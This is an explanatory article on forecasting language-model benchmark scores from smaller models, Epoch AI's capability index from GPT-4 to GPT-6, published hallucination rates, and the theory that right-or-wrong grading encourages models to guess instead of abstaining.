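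However, their result depended on how they measured scale. When they combined each model's scores on standard benchmarks into a measure of general capability, their forecasts of accuracy on two-digit multiplication had a typical error of about 10 percentage points on the stronger models. When they used training compute instead, the error was about 35 points. Compute is a poor basis for comparing models from different developers, because some developers train much more capable models with the same amount.

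Evidence also suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later research in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent" when the metric changed. Other researchers have linked jumps to particular levels of loss, which would make the jumps real changes in the model's behaviour.

Schaeffer's explanation only partly solves the forecaster's problem, even when it is correct. A smooth measure shows small models getting closer to the right answer, but someone who needs a working program or a correct sum cares about the all-or-nothing score. The forecaster still has to work out when models will start getting the whole answer right.

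### Forecasting from small models since GPT-4

One approach is to forecast the loss first and then convert it into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues did this by training a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using less than 1% of the compute for the two larger models they wanted to forecast. They measured each small model's task loss, which is its loss on the text of the correct answer to a test question. They then used a formula based on model size (N) and amount of training data (D) to predict the larger models' task loss, and an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

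The table shows their forecasts for the larger of the two targets, a base model with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens.

| Test | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | 3.7 |
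| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | 11.1 |

The MMLU forecast is impressive, but the scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 86.4% because the test compared the probabilities of full answers instead of asking for a letter. The two ARC forecasts, both on school science questions, failed because two errors added up. The predicted task loss was too high, and the curve that converts loss to accuracy gave too low an accuracy even for the correct loss. The researchers left out two other tests, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because accuracy on them did not rise consistently among the small models.

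Researchers at Apple avoided the intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is accuracy. This formula is almost the same as OpenAI's for HumanEval, but it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms of each problem's score. It has no irreducible term because it assumes that a perfect model could answer every question. That isn't quite true of benchmarks with ambiguous or wrongly marked questions, so Krajewski and colleagues offer a version for them with a maximum accuracy below 100%.

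Multiple-choice scores were first corrected for guessing by subtracting the chance score and rescaling so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. With four options, chance is 25%, so an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20. Without this correction, the prediction formula would count a model that only guesses as having learned a quarter of the material.

They tested the method on twelve benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters. In their comparison of methods, the direct formula's forecasts were off by 1.5 points on average, while those from two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step curves often fitted the small models' results better but gave worse forecasts, so a close fit to past results is not a good guide to a forecast's accuracy.

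Bhagia and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their two-step method predicted accuracy on MMLU and HellaSwag better than a single-step method did. The choice of tests and formulas may explain part of the disagreement. Apple also extrapolated much less far. Its largest target had 6.7 times the compute of the largest models used for the fit, whereas the ladder's targets had roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of its largest model. Apple's lower errors therefore don't show that its formula would have done better on the ladder's harder forecasts.

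In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far such a forecast can reach. They modelled their formula on OpenAI's HumanEval forecast and applied it to mathematics problems, using Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They repeatedly forecast the result of the model trained with the most compute, each time using only models below a certain amount of compute. The forecasts became reliable once they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only models below that level, the errors grew and the fitted values became unstable.

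OpenAI's successful forecast covered three orders of magnitude. This is compatible with the limit of two that Schaeffer and colleagues found, because OpenAI selected problems with measurable pass rates and had designed its training system to be predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues used 128 problems from each of two benchmarks and had to treat partly trained versions of the Pythia models as finished smaller models. Each range may therefore be specific to the models and tests used.

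The newest method, from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), raises scores that would otherwise be near zero by giving models part of the solution. On the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Delphi's models score close to zero until they are trained with about 10²² FLOP. When shown a worked solution with half the words hidden, a model trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

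Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint as well as with compute, and one could substitute for the other. The researchers fitted a single S-shaped curve to both, which in simplified form is:

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

σ is the S-shaped function, C is the logarithm of compute, and H is the amount of help. The small models show how accuracy depends on compute when they have hints. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a large model without any.

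The most demanding forecast used a stronger model that had seen the solution to influence a small model's choice of each token. Using Delphi models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute, it predicted the largest model's GSM8K accuracy of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low. It was still 12 points too low with models that had a tenth of the target's compute, so using larger models helped little while their scores stayed near zero.

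Simpler hints also reduced forecasting errors on harder questions for families of post-trained models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. The median error across all families and tests fell from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the ordinary method used two small Qwen models to forecast nearly 100% accuracy for a larger one that scored 12%, while the forecast made with hints was off by 3 points.

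Hints require correct written solutions, which will become harder to obtain as tests get harder. Random variation between training runs can also make forecasts less accurate. For Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when the researchers trained several copies of most of the smaller models with different random starting points, and 10.2 points when they used only the original copy of each. A developer who wants a good forecast may therefore have to train the same small model more than once.

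### Predictions that need results from the model itself

Some methods produce smaller errors because they use information that doesn't exist before training. Ruan and colleagues' method can predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. They found that three underlying measures accounted for about 97% of the variation between models across eight standard benchmarks. One of these, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. They also accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, which require a series of actions, using models that were much weaker than GPT-4 at such tasks.

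The forecast was possible even though OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's compute, because the method used GPT-4's results on ordinary benchmarks instead. The method therefore could not have produced the forecast before GPT-4 existed. It shows that different abilities tend to improve together, which helps predict how a newly trained model will do on an expensive test. In May 2024, the researchers also recorded forecasts for future open models. Four months later, they checked them against 20 new models, and the forecasts for the four supposedly emergent tasks held up well.

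Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on 144 training runs of open models to predict how a run will continue. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks had an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the actual later loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

However, the network's forecasts use accuracy scores from the first 20% of the run, so they can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. They can also help a developer choose between two runs already in progress. The network correctly predicted which run would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the usual formula. Its forecasts also include a range of likely scores, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the actual scores contained 77.6%. Most scaling-law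 forecasts give only a single number, which doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

### How often the trend is irregular

Low average errors can mislead if researchers choose tests on which progress is smooth. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a simple, predictable relation between loss and accuracy on only 18 (39%). On the others, accuracy fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

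The 39% is not the chance that a forecast for a new frontier model will be right, because some of the irregular tasks might become predictable with larger models or a different formula. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Lourie and colleagues also found that the pattern for a given task could depend on the experiment. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study's models had such similar losses that the trend was hard to see.

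Average scores across many tasks usually change more smoothly than scores on single tasks, because a fall on one test can offset a jump on another. A developer may therefore be able to forecast a general improvement without knowing which tasks will improve. Such a forecast is less useful to someone who depends on a model for one job.

How a model is tested can also change its accuracy. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* that accuracy at a given amount of training compute also depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Forecasters therefore have to test small and large models under the same conditions, which OpenAI did not do when it compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K.

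The training data matters even more. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text alone, scores on common-sense and knowledge tests still followed a smooth curve, but scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance. Scores on both had improved predictably with their usual mixture, which included code and worked mathematics. A curve fitted to small models trained on GPT-3.5's data would likewise have left out the effect of the mathematics problems that OpenAI added for GPT-4.

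## Has accuracy kept rising on a trend from GPT-4 to GPT-6?

Accuracy on general benchmarks has risen fairly steadily since GPT-4, and faster since 2024 than before. Factual errors have changed much less regularly, falling with GPT-4.5, rising with the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and mostly falling since. OpenAI's reported reductions range from 3% to about 80%, depending on the models and the test.

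### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark covers the whole period. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU left later models less than 14 points to gain, while the mathematics problems on which GPT-6 Astra scores 98% would have been far too hard for GPT-4. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses this by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

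The method resembles the one exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has a single level of general capability and each benchmark a level of difficulty:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. α sets how sharply scores rise as models improve, and σ is the S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra can be compared as long as models released between them have scores on both the older and the newer benchmarks.

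Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 120 and 150, and α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 would score about 95% on the first and 50% on the second. A model 14 points more capable would score about 99% and 80%. The same gain in capability barely changes the score on the easy test but adds about 30 percentage points on the hard one, so progress on any one benchmark tends to look slow, then fast, then slow again.

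The size of a point on the index is a convention. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

### How steady the trend has been

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The estimate therefore covers only the period of reasoning models. In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before that. Extending the trend from GPT-4's time would have correctly predicted a rise but underestimated its size.

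GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4, although it disappointed many users. In August 2025, Epoch AI described both the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as major leaps on benchmarks. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including o1 and o3, so users had already seen much of the improvement before GPT-5 came out.

The latest scores are higher still. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. In Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Astra's score was 169 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Astra itself may not have changed, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together and new results can move those of older models. Astra's three-point rise is larger than the earlier two-point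 gap between it and Fable 5.1, so small differences in rank mean little.

Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend. At 14 points a year, the best score would have risen by two or three points in the 67 days after Astra's release, but Fable 5.2 beat Astra by five. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 about a week later. Two models from different companies are better evidence of faster progress than one, but one month's releases are too few to establish a steeper trend.

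### What the index can hide

The trend looks smooth partly because Epoch AI plots the best score so far from any developer, which can't go down. If one company releases a weak model, the line stays flat until someone beats that score.

Scores can fall from one OpenAI model to the next. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws in software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a best score of 66.3% for GPT-6 Sol and 79.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model used more tokens to reach its higher score, and the two did about equally well when they used similar amounts. GPT-6 Sol also costs much less, so it may still be better value.

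A single score also hides differences between fields. Lee calculated separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1.

The measured gain also depends on the choice of tests. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points on Epoch AI's index, which is more than three months of progress at the usual rate. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, the same two models were only 0.3 points apart.

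High scores don't guarantee good work, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Most benchmarks measure only accuracy, so the index can rise while false statements become more common, as they did in some of OpenAI's models in 2025.

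### Factual errors from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI published all the results in this table. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions with one agreed answer, and OpenAI chose ones that its GPT-4-era models tended to get wrong. PersonQA is OpenAI's internal set of questions about public figures. "Flagged conversations" are ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model.

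| Date | Newer model | Compared with | Test | Result for the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 37.1% wrong, down from 61.8% |
| April 2025 | o3 | o1 | PersonQA | 33% wrong, up from 16% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | o1 | PersonQA | 48% wrong, up from 16% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning | o3 | Typical ChatGPT prompts, with web search | About 80% fewer responses with an error |
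| August 2025 | GPT-5, no reasoning | GPT-4o | Typical ChatGPT prompts, with web search | About 45% fewer responses with an error |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, updated | August version | SimpleQA | 52% wrong, up from 49% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Flagged conversations | 3% fewer responses with an error |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Medical, legal and financial prompts | 52.5% fewer false claims |
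| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Flagged conversations | Slightly fewer errors |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | GPT-5.5 Instant | Three sets of difficult prompts | Error rates about 60% lower |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged conversations | Substantially fewer errors |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged conversations | About half as many mistakes |

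GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, which had replaced GPT-4 as ChatGPT's default model in 2024. Both models rarely declined to answer, so nearly every additional correct answer replaced a wrong one.

Two months later, the trend reversed. On PersonQA, o3 gave more correct answers than the older reasoning model o1 (59% against 47%), but also about twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. If the percentages refer to all the questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them, and o3 to 8%. The smaller o4-mini gave fewer correct answers than o1 (36%) and more wrong ones.

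GPT-5 brought the largest reduction in errors in the table, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on the test. OpenAI describes the reasoning version of GPT-5 as the successor to o3 and the other version as the successor to GPT-4o. On typical ChatGPT prompts, with web access for both models, the reasoning version's responses contained an error about 80% less often than o3's. On SimpleQA without web access, it answered 40% of questions wrongly, compared with 46% for o3, and its accuracy was almost the same as o3's, at 55%. GPT-5 therefore did worse than GPT-4.5 at recalling facts, even with reasoning. OpenAI later trained an updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to users in distress, and reported that its SimpleQA accuracy was 44%, down from 46% for the August version.

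In 2026, OpenAI's two lines of models improved at different times. Its main reasoning models made little progress on user-flagged conversations with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then improved with GPT-6. The Instant models, which answered most everyday questions in ChatGPT, improved a great deal in May. The Verge (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on user-flagged conversations.

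The July and August results for GPT-5.6 Sol used different baselines. In July, OpenAI found that the model made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on updated versions of the models, gave error rates about 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, which the updated model was replacing in ChatGPT. Users of Instant got a much more accurate model, but the best available model had improved far less.

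The size of the gain also depended on the prompts in the August tests. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, had error rates more than 60% below GPT-5.5 Instant's on the medical, legal and financial prompts but only about 30% below on the other two sets. The same AI model, with web access, graded the answers in each case.

For flagged conversations, OpenAI records whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the reported errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but its responses contained errors only slightly less often overall. It must therefore have made other mistakes in many of the responses where it avoided the reported one. A user who tests a new model on a mistake they remember could easily overestimate how much it has improved.

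Both measures improved with GPT-6. OpenAI says the gains were largest at very low reasoning settings, where a model answers almost at once. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* attributes the figure of about half as many mistakes for GPT-6 Sol to OpenAI's launch material. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the advances that the two cheaper models share with Astra.

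GPT-6 Sol also shows that factual errors can fall without a general rise in ability. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of debugging AI research and showed no clear improvement in cybersecurity.

### Health questions, from GPT-5 to GPT-6

HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against a list of criteria, provides the closest thing to a continuous series in OpenAI's system cards. HealthBench Professional covers questions that clinicians might ask, and HealthBench Hard is a more difficult set. In April 2026, OpenAI recalculated its earlier models' scores with an updated version of the test, and has used the same scoring since. The scores depend on completeness as well as accuracy, so they don't directly measure factual errors.

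| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 57.7 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 | 50.9 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | 56.8 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 57.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 58.3 | 36.6 |

Even with consistent scoring, progress was irregular. The Professional score rose by less than two points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, with a sharp drop in between, and then by more than 16 points over the next three releases. Extending a straight line through the first four scores would have given a forecast of about 50 for GPT-6 Astra.

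On the original HealthBench, Astra is less than a point ahead of GPT-5. OpenAI believes leading models are close to that test's "noise ceiling", the level above which differences mostly reflect inconsistent grading. OpenAI considers the Professional version a better guide to progress because gains on it have matched gains in other internal tests.

The scores include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the criteria. On the Professional version, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers were about a third longer than GPT-5's, and it scored 6.6 points lower. The length correction accounts for 3.7 of those points, and the other 2.9 come from a decline in the uncorrected score.

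The claim that GPT-6 Sol makes half as many mistakes is also hard to interpret because its answers may be shorter. On HealthBench, they were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the corrected score fell from 57.0 to 53.2. OpenAI notes that such short answers cover fewer of the details that count towards the score. They also give a model fewer chances to make a mistake. In the earlier example of a model with 5% false claims, about 40% of ten-claim responses contained an error. Making 45% fewer claims would lower that to about 25%, even if each claim were just as likely to be false. If GPT-6 Sol's answers to flagged conversations are shorter by a similar amount, that could explain a good part of the improvement.

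### Why the launch figures can't be combined

Multiplying the published error reductions together gives different totals depending on which comparisons are included. Starting from GPT-5.3 Instant, errors fell by 52.5%, then by about 60% and then by half, which would leave GPT-6 Sol with 0.475 × 0.4 × 0.5, or just under 10%, of the original errors. Starting from GPT-5.4, errors fell by 3%, then slightly (say 5%) and then by half, which would leave GPT-6 Sol with 46%.

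Multiplying the steps together would be valid if they all used the same questions, counted errors the same way and tested the same version of each model. The first chain begins with false claims in answers to medical, legal and financial prompts and ends with mistakes in flagged conversations. Its middle step uses an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the final step may start from a different version. The choice of version could matter a great deal, since the July version scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional and the August version scored 54.0. OpenAI probably ran the August model with less reasoning, but the 6.5-point gap is larger than Astra's lead over the July version.

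A model can change without getting a new name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both May and June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published 15 days after those models' release, describes new versions of both. An older model's score on the same test can also change between reports. OpenAI reported a PersonQA hallucination rate for o1 of 20% in February 2025 and 16% in April.

Flagged conversations also bias the comparison in favor of newer models, because they contain questions that earlier models got wrong. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 100 out of 1,000 questions wrongly, and 40 of those questions are the same. If users flag all of the old model's mistakes, the test will consist of the 100 questions the old model got wrong, and the new model will get only 40 of them wrong. The new model will appear to make 60% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate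 overall. In practice, the old model would get some of the questions right on a second attempt, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

The bias is probably weaker when most of the flagged mistakes come from models older than the two being compared. OpenAI doesn't say which models produced the mistakes, so outsiders can't correct for the bias. It warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. If errors on them halve, errors for the average user could therefore fall by more or less than half.

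## Why do models that know more still give false answers?

Most false answers occur when a model lacks the correct answer but answers anyway. Training a larger model on more data leaves fewer gaps in its knowledge, but doesn't necessarily make it more likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Accuracy can therefore rise while false answers stay common. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on a hard test of factual recall, yet when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

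### How much a model knows

Larger models generally remember more facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each question asks for a short, exact answer, such as a name or a date, which the model has to give from memory, without searching the web. Among models whose developers publish their size, accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters.

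Developers of the leading commercial models rarely disclose their size, but Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. Grok 4 tied with GPT-5 for the highest accuracy, 39%, at the launch of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) suggests that Grok 4's size may have helped. The link between size and accuracy is only a correlation, since larger models often also differ from smaller ones in their data and training.

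Recall also depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts mention it. Other people's birthdays may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all. Learning a million other birthdays doesn't help a model work out a missing one, because birthdays follow no pattern.

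Some mistakes aren't caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday. That may be why GPT-5 was only slightly better than o3 at recalling facts without web access, even though it was much stronger overall.

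### Why predicting text produces false statements

A base model can produce false statements even if everything in its training data is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by relating the task of writing true statements to that of classifying statements as valid or invalid.

They turn the base model into a classifier and test it on a mixture of statements. Half are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn at random from all the plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the base model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The proof shows that:

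error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the base model writes something false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that the classifier would accept and the share of the training text it would accept.

The factor of 2 comes from adding up two kinds of misclassification. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of its output. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the training text. If the model is well calibrated, about 20% of its output is also below the threshold. Nearly all of that 20% must be false, because valid statements are much rarer than possible errors, and the few below the threshold each have a low probability.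 This brings the model's error rate to about 30%. The misclassification rate is the average of 10% and 20%, or 15%, and doubling it gives 30%.

If a person's birthday was never in the training data, the classifier can do no better than chance at telling the one right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it is wrong about half the time. The formula implies that a base model that gives a date for such people will be wrong nearly every time.

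Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training data with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but they are used to estimate how many others it never saw.

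The full bound subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20%, each question has 364 wrong dates, and there are a billion training examples, a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least 18.9%. With only a million examples, the minimum would be about 8%, so the result is most informative for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to s, so the minimum can't be much higher in this setting.

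The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. A larger model can store more of the facts in its training data, but it can't recover facts missing from that data. More data fills some of the gaps, but it also adds new people and events that appear only once.

The proof applies to facts that follow no pattern and to training data without mistakes. Real data contain mistakes, which a model can repeat, so actual error rates may be higher. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counts as a fact anything that the source of the training documents could contain, whether or not it is true. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a true sentence that is absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 proof also covers hallucination in the ordinary sense of a plausible falsehood.

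The theory also doesn't imply that false answers are inevitable in a finished product. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model can usually reduce its loss by correcting a mismatch between its probabilities and the text. Post-training is designed for other goals, and GPT-4 lost much of its calibration during it. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never give a false answer, but it would be badly calibrated as measured by δ, because "I don't know" appears far less often in ordinary text.

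### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average.

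Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 40. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60% with no false answers, while the second guesses and scores 68% on average, with 32 false answers. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy will rank the second model higher.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a model is right with probability p and loses k points for a wrong answer, its expected score from guessing is:

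p − k(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores zero. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, guessing raises its expected score only if p > k(1 − p), or equivalently p > k/(1 + k). To set a particular confidence threshold t, the examiner makes the penalty k equal to t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score from guessing at 20% confidence |
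|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | Above 20% | 0 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −2.2 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −7.0 |

Kalai and colleagues state a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. WildBench, the exception, scores answers from 1 to 10, but may still rate an honest "I don't know" below an answer containing false statements. The paper argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. It proposes that the main benchmarks penalise wrong answers and state in their instructions how confident a model should be before answering. A model could then use that threshold to decide whether to answer each question, much as students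 do in exams that deduct marks for mistakes.

This explains the incentive well, but it doesn't establish how much of the problem the incentive causes. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, offer a mathematical argument and a review of benchmarks, not an experiment that trained the same model under different grading rules. Developers can also train models to abstain even if the models lose some points on benchmarks, and some have.

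Web search reduces errors by supplying missing facts, but when a search finds nothing useful, a model under right-or-wrong grading still scores better by guessing.

### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

AA-Omniscience measures what a model knows separately from how it behaves when it doesn't know. The model is instructed to say so if it doesn't know the answer, because that is better than getting it wrong. Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

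The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. Its overall score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Each incorrect answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The instructions don't include this penalty, so the model has to set its own confidence threshold for answering.

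Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of every 100 questions, the model got 57 right and about 37 wrong (86% of the remaining 43). The other 6 were abstentions or partly correct answers. Its index score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 20, which matches 57 minus 37.

The table gives the same breakdown for two competitors. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were calculated from its hallucination rate and its index score of 26.

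| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 36% |

The share of GPT-5.5's answers that were false is much lower than its hallucination rate of 86%. It gave a clearly right or wrong answer to 94 questions and got 37 of them wrong, or 39%. The equivalent figure is about 30% for Opus 4.7 and 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

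Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right answer does. GPT-5.5 gave 11 more right answers than Opus 4.7 and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than 11/17, or about 0.65, as much harm as a right answer does good. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gave 2 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, which lowers that threshold to about 0.13. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably choose GPT-5.5, but someone who relies on the answers without checking probably shouldn't.

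The tendency to guess fell sharply in OpenAI's next major release. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. If Sol's accuracy was about the same as GPT-5.5's, wrong answers fell from roughly 40 to 20 in every 100 questions. Only about 4 of those 20 fewer wrong answers would come from knowing more, and the other 16 from guessing less. On a September 2026 version of the leaderboard, Astra had the highest index score, 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

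This result, from an outside tester using different questions, supports OpenAI's report of substantially fewer factual errors in GPT-6 Astra. But the absolute rates vary widely between tests. Astra's rate on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark was only 4.2%, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lowered the figure to 2% on launch day.

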